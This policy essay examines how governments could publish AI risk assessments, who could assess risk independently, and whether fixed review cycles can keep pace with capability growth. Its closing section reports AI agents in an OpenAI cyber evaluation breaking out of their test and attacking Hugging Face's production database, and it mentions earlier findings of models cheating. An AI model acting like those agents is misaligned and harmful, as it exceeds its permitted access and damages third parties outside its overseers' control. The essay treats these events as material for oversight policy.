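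Intelligence sources need stronger protection. Suppose only four members of a gang know that it plans to attack a water company in March. If the published national review described such an attack as likely in March, the gang would soon suspect an informer or a tapped telephone. Removing the gang's name would not help, because the members would recognise their own plan. This objection applies to publishing any assumption that rests on a few secret reports, but not to a general statement that criminals are interested in AI, which security chiefs already make in public.

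For biological risks, officials have to separate consequences from methods. Hospitals need to know how many patients to prepare for, how quickly they might arrive, and whether the disease spreads through the air, but not which organism someone might modify or which laboratory step an AI model helped with. Britain's public register already describes an unknown "disease X" in this way. The objection is a good reason to keep test questions and laboratory results secret, but most planning assumptions don't need to include either.

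Officials may also write vague assumptions if they know the public will read them. A department that expects only two months' warning might write that warning "could be limited", because an exact figure would alarm people or expose the lack of a plan. The public report of the US Quadrennial Defense Review was often vague like this, but its classified supplement was incomplete too. A law that requires a number, a date and a reason would make vagueness easier to detect. A department could still choose a comfortable number, so someone with access to the secret evidence would have to check the published figure against it.

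### Does the comparison with export controls hold?

De Mooy argues that governments solved a similar problem long ago, when they restricted exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Governments publish technical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, so that companies can tell whether the rules apply to them. By her account, the government's methods of assessment stay classified. She proposes the same split for AI. The threshold would be public, so that developers know whether to expect a review, and the tests of how dangerous a model is would be secret.

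The comparison is reasonable in one respect. The Congressional Research Service also likens covered frontier models to technologies under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods. Publishing the length of an encryption key doesn't reveal which codes an intelligence agency can break. Similarly, announcing that the government will review any model able to take over a corporate network without help would not reveal which attacks on its own systems the government would miss.

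But a company can read a key's length from its own design, whereas a developer has to test a model to find out what it can do. Results also vary with how the test is run, as they did for GPT-5.3 Codex when researchers raised its token limit. A public capability threshold without a public test would leave some developers unsure whether it applied to them. If the government published its own test, though, a developer could train a model on the answers or adjust it to score just below the threshold.

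The amount of computation used in training is easier to check. But developers can stay under such a limit by using more efficient methods, and De Mooy points out that they can also divide up the training or improve a finished model with additional training that takes little computation. She would therefore use computation only as an initial screen, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after training. Her proposal is workable with these additions, but more complicated than the rules for encryption.

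Export rules also have more legal force than voluntary reviews. A company that breaks an export rule can face penalties, so it has a strong claim to know the rule in advance, whereas a developer can decline a voluntary review. This difference would justify more secrecy about reviews if the government had no other way of restricting a model, but the June directive to Anthropic used export-control powers. The government invoked those powers over a concern it had not disclosed, which shows that public thresholds do not guarantee an open process.

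The comparison supports publishing planning assumptions while protecting the methods behind them. That works well for an assumption such as "four months", which reveals little about how officials reached it, but badly when the assumption itself is sensitive. If officials published an assumption that water companies cannot detect a particular type of intrusion, keeping their method secret would not protect the companies.

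### Ways to publish part of an assumption

A government can choose between five main designs, or use different ones for different assumptions.

| Design | Who can check the assumption | Can local services plan with it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone, immediately | Yes | Attackers can read it too |
| Public report with a classified annex | Anyone for the report; cleared readers for the annex | Yes, if the report contains the figure | Officials can move awkward figures to the annex |
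| Range instead of a value | Anyone, approximately | Only if the report says which part of the range to use | A wide range can hide a poor estimate |
| Delayed release | Anyone, but later | No | An error may come to light after the damage |
| Disclosure to a cleared panel or committee | A few people | No | Everyone else has to trust them |

A range is useful for showing uncertainty but is an unreliable way to conceal a figure. Suppose officials want to conceal that a figure is between 3 and 4 months, so they publish a range of 3 to 7 months in one edition and 2 to 4 months in the next. If the true figure has not changed, anyone who compares the two reports can work out that it is between 3 and 4 months.

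Delayed release works best when an event, rather than a set date, triggers publication. A fixed delay of two years could expose a weakness that nobody has repaired, or hide one that companies repaired long ago. A law could instead require publication once most of the affected companies have made the repair, with a final deadline so that a slow department couldn't keep its failure secret indefinitely.

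A cleared panel can see the evidence that the public can't. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the Pentagon designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards used to evaluate frontier models. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money, but their reliance on government contracts could make them reluctant to embarrass their sponsors. The panel should therefore have to publish at least one sentence on whether it considers the government's figure for each secret assumption reasonable.

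A statute could make publication the default and require officials to give a written reason for every assumption they withhold. De Mooy suggests a public log of waivers, automatic notice to Congress or an inspector general when an agency fails to report, and a sunset clause if the failures continue. Such rules would make excessive secrecy visible, though a determined administration could still cite national security for every assumption. The next federal report on AI could use the same approach without a statute. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is due around the start of February 2027, counting from the announcement on 4 October.

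### Four assumptions and the design that suits each

**Capability growth.** The government should publish this assumption in full, including the trend it expects and the result that would lead it to revise the assumption. Most of the evidence is already public, so attackers would learn little. AISI publishes models' success rates on simulated attacks, and the cost of an attempt, without making the attacks easy to repeat. American practice has been less consistent. De Mooy and Hickok mention reports that, days after the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. But in July CAISI and AISI published their results for Kimi K3, so either the instruction did not cover every model or it did not last.

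Results from unreleased models are an exception because they can reveal a company's plans to its competitors, and the government depends on that company's cooperation for access to the model. Officials can include these results in the national trend without naming the model, and publish the details when the company releases it. If only one company has such a model, even the trend may identify it, so officials should withhold the figure until release.

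A public report with a classified annex suits the warning time assumption best. The report should give one planning value, such as four months, along with a range. If it gave only a range of three to seven months, a water company short of money could choose seven and claim to be following the national plan. The annex should contain the secret parts of the calculation, such as how long each laboratory has had a capability and how quickly it usually informs the government.

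A gang would gain little from learning that defenders expect to have four months, because it would still have to wait for an open-weight model. A foreign state that had already stolen a closed model would gain more, because it would know that the public plan did not account for the theft. The government can reduce this advantage by also preparing for theft. It should keep any evidence of a particular theft in the annex.

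Information about detection gaps needs the most protection. A cleared panel should see the full list of attacks that defenders can't detect, and each company should learn immediately about the gaps in its own systems. The public report can give a national total, such as 12 of 40 test intrusions detected (invented figures), if it covers enough companies to conceal which ones failed. A regional figure covering only three companies would come close to revealing them.

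The details can be published once most companies have installed the fix. Publishing them on the day the maker releases the fix is too early, as the experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox showed. If a gap has no known fix, as with an old pump controller that cannot record intrusions, the details may have to stay secret until the companies replace the equipment, while the panel reports publicly on how many such gaps remain.

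Intelligence agencies' estimates of who wants to attack, and how soon, should go only to a security-cleared committee. Many of these estimates depend on a few secret sources, and publishing some estimates could endanger an informer's family even years later.

A government can publish a planning assumption and keep the forecast behind it secret, because the two need not match. It could tell water companies to prepare for at least one serious AI-assisted attack on the sector each year, while its agencies might privately expect one every five years, or know of a group planning one next month. If the public figure stays cautious and doesn't change with every secret report, attackers cannot infer from it what the agencies know. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the figure is sensibly cautious or exaggerated by a department that wants a larger budget. The committee would have to compare the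 public figure with the secret estimates and say openly if the difference was too great to justify.

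## Who could assess the risk independently?

No existing body could give legislators an independent estimate of the national risk from AI unless its legal position changed. The government testing institutes in Britain and the United States understand frontier models well, but they belong to the departments that would write or defend a review. Auditors and academies are harder for a minister to control, but they have few people who can test a model and no general right to demand one from a developer.

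An assessor needs to be independent of both the government and the developers. A minister may prefer a low risk estimate because a high one costs money, and a developer may prefer it because a high one could delay a product. Protecting the assessor from one can make it more dependent on the other. For instance, if developers funded the assessor so that ministers couldn't cut its budget, the developers could cut it themselves.

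### Six tests of independence

1. Who appoints and dismisses the assessor? An official whom a minister can dismiss at any time may hesitate to report bad news. A fixed term helps, especially if dismissal requires misconduct and the legislature's consent.
2. Who pays? A department that controls the money can respond to a critical report by cutting next year's budget. A legislature can prevent this by voting the money for several years at once.
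3. What evidence can the assessor demand? Without a right to see government files and developers' test results, the assessor sees only what they choose to show.
4. Who sets the questions? A government can get a reassuring answer from an honest assessor by asking only about dangers it has already dealt with.
5. Does the assessor publish the findings unaltered? Some evidence has to stay secret, but the department should not be able to edit the conclusions.
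6. Must the government answer? A useful duty sets a deadline and requires a reply to each finding.

Counting how many tests an assessor passes would be misleading, because failing one can cancel the rest. An assessor with a secure job but no access to unpublished evidence can only comment on what the government has already published. Whether the government has a duty to respond affects an estimate's usefulness more than its independence. The Climate Change Committee, for example, could publish what it liked about Britain's adaptation plans, but the plans remained weak.

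### Three kinds of assessor

The earlier reviews used three kinds of assessor: a senior official with a protected right to dissent, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; a temporary outside panel, such as the National Defense Panel; and a permanent statutory adviser, such as the Climate Change Committee. The table shows how each would typically perform.

| Test | Senior official | Temporary panel | Permanent adviser |
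|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Government | Legislators and ministers can share it | Fixed terms, often chosen by ministers |
| Money | Department's budget | One grant | Regular budget, which ministers may squeeze |
| Evidence | Most government files | Whatever it has time to request | Whatever the statute allows |
| Questions | Mostly the department's | Set by the law that creates it | Its own, within a legal remit |
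| Publication | Only if the law protects it | One report | Regular reports |
| Government's answer | Rarely required | Hard to enforce once the panel has dissolved | The adviser can check it |

A senior official costs almost nothing extra, can read secret intelligence, and can object while the review is being written. For AI, this could be a chief scientific adviser or the head of a cyber agency. But an official who disagrees has to contradict colleagues in public and then go on working with them, so readers cannot tell whether silence means agreement or reluctance. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the official to publish a separate probability for each main risk with every review, whether or not it differs from the review's own.

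Temporary panels can attract people who wouldn't take a permanent government job, and their members have no past estimates to defend. But a panel with a year to work may spend three months on security clearances and two on drafting, which leaves seven for the analysis. When the panel dissolves, what it learned is lost. Members who expect to return to a developer or a government contractor may also let their job prospects influence their judgment.

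A permanent adviser is the best choice for a recurring review because it can measure the same thing in each edition and remember what ministers promised last time. It tends to fail slowly, as ministers leave seats empty or hold its budget flat while prices rise. It can also become reluctant to change its estimates. After putting a risk at 1 per cent for five years, it may find it embarrassing to say 5 per cent, even when the evidence has changed. Legislators could appoint a temporary panel every few years, or after a serious surprise, to check the permanent adviser's work.

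### The British and American testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute protects it, so a minister could merge it with another team or change its priorities without asking Parliament. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* reports that the government once said it would give the institute a statutory footing. When an MP asked about statutory powers in July 2025, the minister promised no such powers and replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

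AISI has more resources than any comparable body. It reports £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily.

The AI Security Institute can also be frank. On 29 November 2026 its directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a warning, which de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the directors were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Prime Minister's office published the letter the next day, and Burnham quoted it to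 a parliamentary committee. This is good evidence that the institute is candid but weaker evidence that it is independent, because the warning supported the international agreement on AI that Burnham wanted.

The institute's closeness to ministers has advantages and drawbacks. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* mentions such links in explaining why AISI appears to have more influence in government than its American counterpart. The drawback is that an assessor who has advised on a policy would later have to judge whether it worked.

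Congress has not formally authorised the Commerce Department's CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

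CAISI also shows the risk of leaving the person in charge unprotected from dismissal. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Two months later the administration interrupted publication of CAISI's assessments. The center appears to have tested Anthropic's model just before the government restricted it in June, but the results seem to have had little effect on that decision.

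Transformer also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which could have reported weaknesses in secret.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give CAISI a legal basis, but that would solve only part of the problem. The House Science Committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). As drafted that month, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce appoint the director, with no fixed term. Developers would take part voluntarily, and the director could choose whether to publish an evaluation. Information from a developer would stay secret unless the developer consented to its release, so a company could keep the most damaging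 details out of a public report.

One useful protection in the bill is that the director could send assessments to the National Security Council and the White House science office without going through the Secretary. The bill would also create a yearly report to Congress covering dangerous capabilities AI might plausibly gain in the coming years. But the Secretary would submit that report, so Congress would still be reading the department's view. The bill would authorise $20 million a year and expire after five years.

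### Auditors, academies, a commission and the UN

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) comes closest to passing the tests. Under Title 31 of the US Code, the President appoints its head, the Comptroller General, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission recommends candidates. The Comptroller General serves a 15-year term, and the President cannot dismiss them. Congress provides the GAO's budget. The GAO can start studies itself as well as answer requests from Congress, and it publishes most of its reports. Agencies must tell Congress within 180 days what they have done about its recommendations.

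The GAO's legal right to evidence is too limited for a review of AI. It can demand records from federal agencies and go to court to get them, except for some intelligence records. It can subpoena a private company only for records that a law or an agreement already entitles it to see. Congress could amend the law to include developers' safety records, but the GAO would still need people who could interpret them. Estimating the risk of an AI-assisted attack would be much harder than checking the 2010 defence review for missing items.

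Congress also has to want an assessment of the risk. The draft described by FedScoop would have the GAO examine how well agencies are adopting AI and which laws burden it. A February 2026 Senate bill would ask for a review of regulations that may hinder AI innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Both reviews would be legitimate, but neither would assess how dangerous AI is.

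The US National Academies are private bodies that advise the government on science. The 1863 charter of the National Academy of Sciences requires it to investigate scientific subjects at the government's request and expense. The academy chooses the members of each committee, and federal law bars an agency from using a committee's advice if the agency managed or controlled that committee. These rules are a good defence against political editing. However, the agency that commissions a study usually sets the question, the academies cannot compel a developer to give evidence, and their studies often take a year or more.

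A new commission could pass all six tests on paper, because Congress would write its rules from scratch. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 could issue subpoenas, and Congress could give an AI commission the same power over developers. So far, though, Congress has discussed committees of its own members. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Such a panel could question officials and companies in public, but politicians from the governing party would have an interest in its findings.

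The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them, so no single government can choose the assessors. The panel publishes a yearly summary of existing research on AI, excluding military uses, and the General Assembly asked the UN to support it from existing resources. It has no right to inspect a model or a national security file. A national assessor could use the panel's report as a neutral account of the science, much as the Pentagon had to use the UN climate panel's projections, but could not learn from it whether the country's water companies would notice an intruder.

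| Body | Appointment | Money | Evidence from developers | Questions | Publication | Government must answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department | £66 million a year, plus new funds | Voluntary | AISI and its department | Frequent, no legal guarantee | No |
| US CAISI | Commerce Department, with White House intervention | About $15 million in 2026 | Voluntary | The administration | At the administration's discretion | No |
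| GAO | President and Senate, 15-year term | Congress | Only where a law or agreement allows | Congress or the GAO | Usual, except for secret material | Yes, on recommendations |
| US National Academies | Academies choose committees | Usually the commissioning agency | Voluntary | Usually the commissioning agency | Usual, except for secret material | No |
| New commission | Set by statute | Set by statute | Could include subpoenas | Set by statute | Could be guaranteed | Could be required |
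| UN panel | General Assembly | UN resources | Voluntary | General Assembly | Yearly summary | No |

Dividing the work would be better than asking any one of these bodies to do everything. In the United States, CAISI could test the models while an office within the GAO, with a few specialists of its own, produced and signed the national estimate. Britain could keep AISI as the main laboratory and create a small statutory adviser with the right to see AISI's results and request new tests. A large new body would have to recruit from the same small group of experts and could weaken the institutes whose evidence it needed.

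### When the experts work for the developers

Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates go straight into the private sector. Academics often depend on companies for computing power, and Hatheway argues that this influences which questions they study.

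Governments also find it hard to hire these people. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that federal pay is normally capped at $195,200 a year, or $250,600 for a few senior posts, while a typical software engineer in the industry earns more than $500,000. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. The institute, an advocacy group that supports the Trump administration, proposes a reserve of specialists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies.

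A part-time reserve could help an agency install software, but its members would be poorly suited to assess national risk. For example, if an assessor held $2 million of shares in a developer and a critical finding would lower the share price by 10 per cent, signing the finding would cost the assessor $200,000, roughly a year's federal salary.

Excluding everyone with recent industry experience would create a different problem, because even an engineer who left a laboratory two years ago may not know how its newest models work or where to look for signs of cheating. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that the center is widely thought to have some of Washington's strongest technical staff. Burns's removal also shows that a government can use someone's former employer as a reason to remove them, even if they might have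 been independent of both the employer and the government.

A workable compromise is to separate technical work from the final judgement. People with current ties to a developer could explain how a model works and help design tests, but would not sign the estimate. Former employees could sign it after selling their shares and waiting a set period. Federal law already allows the academies to appoint an expert with an unavoidable conflict to a committee if they promptly disclose the conflict. A national assessor could use the same rule for a subject on which every competent expert has ties to a developer.

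Developers can also influence an assessor through free credits and early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to a British biosecurity initiative, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits do not go to AISI, but they are worth about three times its annual budget, which suggests how heavily a public body could come to rely on a company's support. Early access has a similar effect, because a developer can withdraw it. AISI has nevertheless published unflattering results, such as its findings on cheating.

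### What would carry over from company audits?

The most detailed recent plan for managing these conflicts, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), proposes that private auditors verify individual developers' safety claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. At present, developers usually give assessors access through individual contracts and can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published.

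Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to a model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance documents and staff. How much access auditors get would depend on how much confidence the audit is meant to provide. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share.

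One proposal for auditing AI companies defines four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even with generous access, a national assessor would therefore depend partly on developers telling the truth, and it should state how much its estimate relies on this.

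Their safeguards against conflicts of interest are:

- compulsory disclosure of financial relationships;
- standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor;
- a waiting period for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction;
- research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

Payment is the hardest of these to settle. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would let a developer pay its evaluator if the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. It is hard to see how anyone would prove this. An auditor with five customers who each pay £2 million a year could lose a fifth of its income by upsetting one of them. If a law instead required each developer to pay £2 million into a common fund, and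 a public body assigned the auditors, no developer could punish a critical report by dropping its auditor.

A national assessment could use the same disclosure, waiting periods and secure access. It could also adopt the proposals that auditors choose their own measures and that companies may correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. A government department should likewise be allowed only to correct factual errors.

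Other parts would need to change because the assessor would be examining the government. Standard contracts stop a developer from shopping for a favourable auditor, but a minister could still shop for favourable assessors by choosing new panel members for every review. Fixed terms and shared control over appointments deal with that risk. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A minister who could withdraw a national assessor's accreditation could use that power to put pressure on the assessor, so a committee of the legislature should supervise the assessor instead.

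Auditing is also a more limited task than assessing national risk. An auditor can compare a company's claim with its records, but a risk assessor has no records to show how many serious attacks a country will suffer next year.

Private auditors may not be the best choice for the company audits. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government might assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Khan also criticises OpenAI's proposal that CAISI develop its evaluation methods with the companies it would measure. Developers' knowledge would improve the tests, but a company could steer the method away from its model's weaknesses. The assessor should therefore consult developers but make the final choice of method alone.

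### Estimating the risk and accepting it

An assessor estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Someone else then has to decide how much of that risk the country should accept. That decision depends on more than the facts, because money spent on protecting water companies can't be spent on hospitals, and slowing AI down could delay useful medicines.

The argument for leaving this decision to elected ministers is that voters can remove them. Experts on AI have no special authority to decide how much tax money to spend to save a life, or whether to put a small town in more danger to make a city safer. An assessor who tried to decide these questions would also lose credibility with readers who disagreed with the political choices, even if the risk estimate was sound.

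The reply is that ministers can disguise a decision to accept a risk as a lower estimate of it. Suppose a cyber attack would cost the country £10 billion, and a £150 million yearly programme would cut its probability by two-thirds. If the yearly chance is 3 per cent, the programme prevents an expected loss of

2/3 × 0.03 × £10 billion = £200 million

and is worth its cost. If officials write 2 per cent instead, the expected saving falls to about £133 million and the programme looks wasteful. A minister who doesn't want to pay can therefore avoid saying "I accept a 3 per cent chance of disaster" by persuading the authors to change one digit.

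This danger is a reason to give the estimate to an independent assessor and leave the decision with ministers. Britain already divides economic policy this way. The Office for Budget Responsibility forecasts the public finances, while the Chancellor decides on taxes and spending. For AI, the assessor would publish the estimate before ministers responded. Ministers could reject it, but they would have to give their own figure and the evidence for it. They would also have to state in writing which risk they accepted and why.

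The two jobs still overlap in places. AISI's letter found "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. But whether a technique is adequate depends partly on how much danger people will tolerate. Khan notes a similar problem in OpenAI's proposal, which attaches important duties to "severe risk" without defining it. An assessor could avoid such words by estimating how likely a safeguard is to fail and how much damage would follow.

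Estimates also involve choices about caution. If the evidence supports anything from 1 to 6 per cent, an assessor who reports only a single figure, whether 2 or 6, has already made part of the minister's decision. The assessor should publish the whole range with a best estimate, and the legislature should decide in the statute which kinds of harm to count. Ministers could still plan for 6 per cent, but it would be clear that they had chosen the extra caution.

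## Can a fixed review cycle keep pace with frontier AI?

A fixed cycle cannot keep a review's account of AI models up to date, because their measured abilities may grow many times over between editions. It works better for subjects that change slowly, such as emergency powers and the condition of water networks. A government could keep a fixed date for the whole review and revise the parts that change quickly sooner, but it would need a clear rule for when to revise them.

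### How far models move between editions

If a measured capability doubles every d months, it grows over T months by a factor of

2^(T/d)

Writing the review takes time too. If the authors stop collecting evidence m months before publication, that evidence is T + m months old when the next edition comes out. The last two columns of the table add six months of preparation.

| Review cycle | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months, with preparation | Every 7 months, with preparation |
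|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times | 23 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times | 180 times | 20 times |
| 48 months | 4,100 times | 116 times | 11,600 times | 210 times |

Britain's Climate Change Act requires the independent committee to deliver its advice at least six months before the government's report is due, which is a modest lead time.

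A legislature can also use the formula to work out how long a cycle it can afford. If a plan still works after the capability has grown by a factor of F, the longest safe cycle is

T = d × log₂(F) − m

If a plan can withstand eightfold growth and each review takes six months to prepare, the longest workable review cycle is 6 months on the faster trend and 15 months on the slower one. If preparation takes a year, a review is out of date on the day it appears under the faster trend. Shortening preparation by three months helps as much as shortening the cycle by three months, and it doesn't require officials to write more reviews.

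### What the doubling times measure

Both figures come from tests of software work. For the seven-month figure, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), working with colleagues at METR, timed skilled people on a set of tasks. They found that the length of task the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they suspected that the trend had sped up in 2024. The four-month figure is AISI's estimate from METR's later data. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months if it included Claude Mythos Preview.

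The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. With an enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. At the 89-day rate, task length would grow about 17 times in a year, twice as much as in the table's faster column. Rounding also affects the projections. METR describes 196 days as seven months, but over four years a doubling time of 196 days gives growth of about 175 times, while seven months gives 116 times.

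The growth rate of time horizons is still more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were consistently too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out when this year's figure is divided by last year's, so a review can report growth between editions with more confidence than the horizon in either. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

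Task length is also not a measure of risk. A model that can handle tasks eight times as long does not make a successful attack on a water company eight times as likely, because the attacker still has to reach the network and get past its defences. Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for the models than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that its tasks are tidier than most paid work and that AI agents do worse on messier ones.

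Evidence from real work suggests that AI agents are less capable than tests indicate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on these tests greatly overstate what agents can do inside companies. He finds that the length of research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart would predict.

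The same company's figures are less reassuring at lower success rates. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, which means that the length of task they could complete about one time in four more than doubled in seven months. The 80 per cent figure is the right one for a hospital deciding whether to rely on an agent, but a planner worried about criminals should look at the lower success rates, because criminals can try the same attack many times.

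### Could the trend itself speed up?

A legislature that fixes a review cycle for ten years is relying on the doubling time not getting shorter. If the doubling time halves, the growth factor between reviews is squared, so 8-fold growth between yearly reviews would become 64-fold.

The strongest evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from one company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the late summer and autumn of 2026. They concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range METR considered plausible as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, though it was very unsure of that share. It saw no major obstacle that would stop progress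 over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR warns that its index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The finding is still a good reason not to write any fixed trend into law, though it is too uncertain to supply a statutory figure itself.

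METR published another update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve quickly where a computer could check the answer. But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. A review that reported only results that a computer could check would overstate how fast AI is improving at work that requires judgement.

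AISI has already had to revise its estimate of how quickly AI cyber capabilities are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, a figure ministers publicised in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. In May it reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, and said it was unclear whether they marked a new one.

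A two-yearly review that went to press in November 2025 would have given the water companies a forecast of eightfold growth before the next edition. Three months later, the same calculation gave about 34-fold growth. Leaving out any single model still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5 months, so the revision did not depend on one exceptional model. The reviewers could not have predicted the change, but they could have promised to correct the figure if AISI's estimate moved by more than a third.

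### Summer 2026, date by date

In July 2026 the British government published a new edition of its National Risk Register in the same week as the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack was one of the most serious AI incidents so far, and its July dates come from OpenAI's technical report and press coverage from August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation attack Hugging Face |
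| 14 July | The UK government publishes the register |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents probably carried out the attack |
| Early August | The NCSC comments on the summer's incidents |
| 7 September | AI minister Kanishka Narayan tells the Commons that AI agents can increasingly act on their own |
| 12 October | Narayan announces plans for responding to serious incidents |

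The agents got into Hugging Face's production database, according to ITPro. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The NCSC's technology chief responded that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough, and called for real-time oversight and clear plans for unexpected events.

On 12 October the government was still writing such plans, with help from the NCSC and AISI. Narayan also announced that the government would use AI more to repair its systems, and said Britain would explore ways to verify developers' claims independently. Ministers were still considering a duty to report near misses, and Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that it might apply only to the victims of an incident and not to the AI companies.

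Twelve weeks had passed since OpenAI identified its agents. That is quick for a government that has to consult several departments, but if task lengths double every four months, they grow by about 60 per cent in that time.

The register came out the day after the July attack ended, too soon for any review to describe it, but a better review could have exposed the lack of a plan. Two months earlier, AISI had reported that a model could complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Reviewers preparing the register could have asked what would happen if a model with those skills left its test, who would call the developer, and who could order the company to stop its agents. They could also have written down the assumption that developers keep their agents contained during tests, so that readers would have known on 20 July that it was false.

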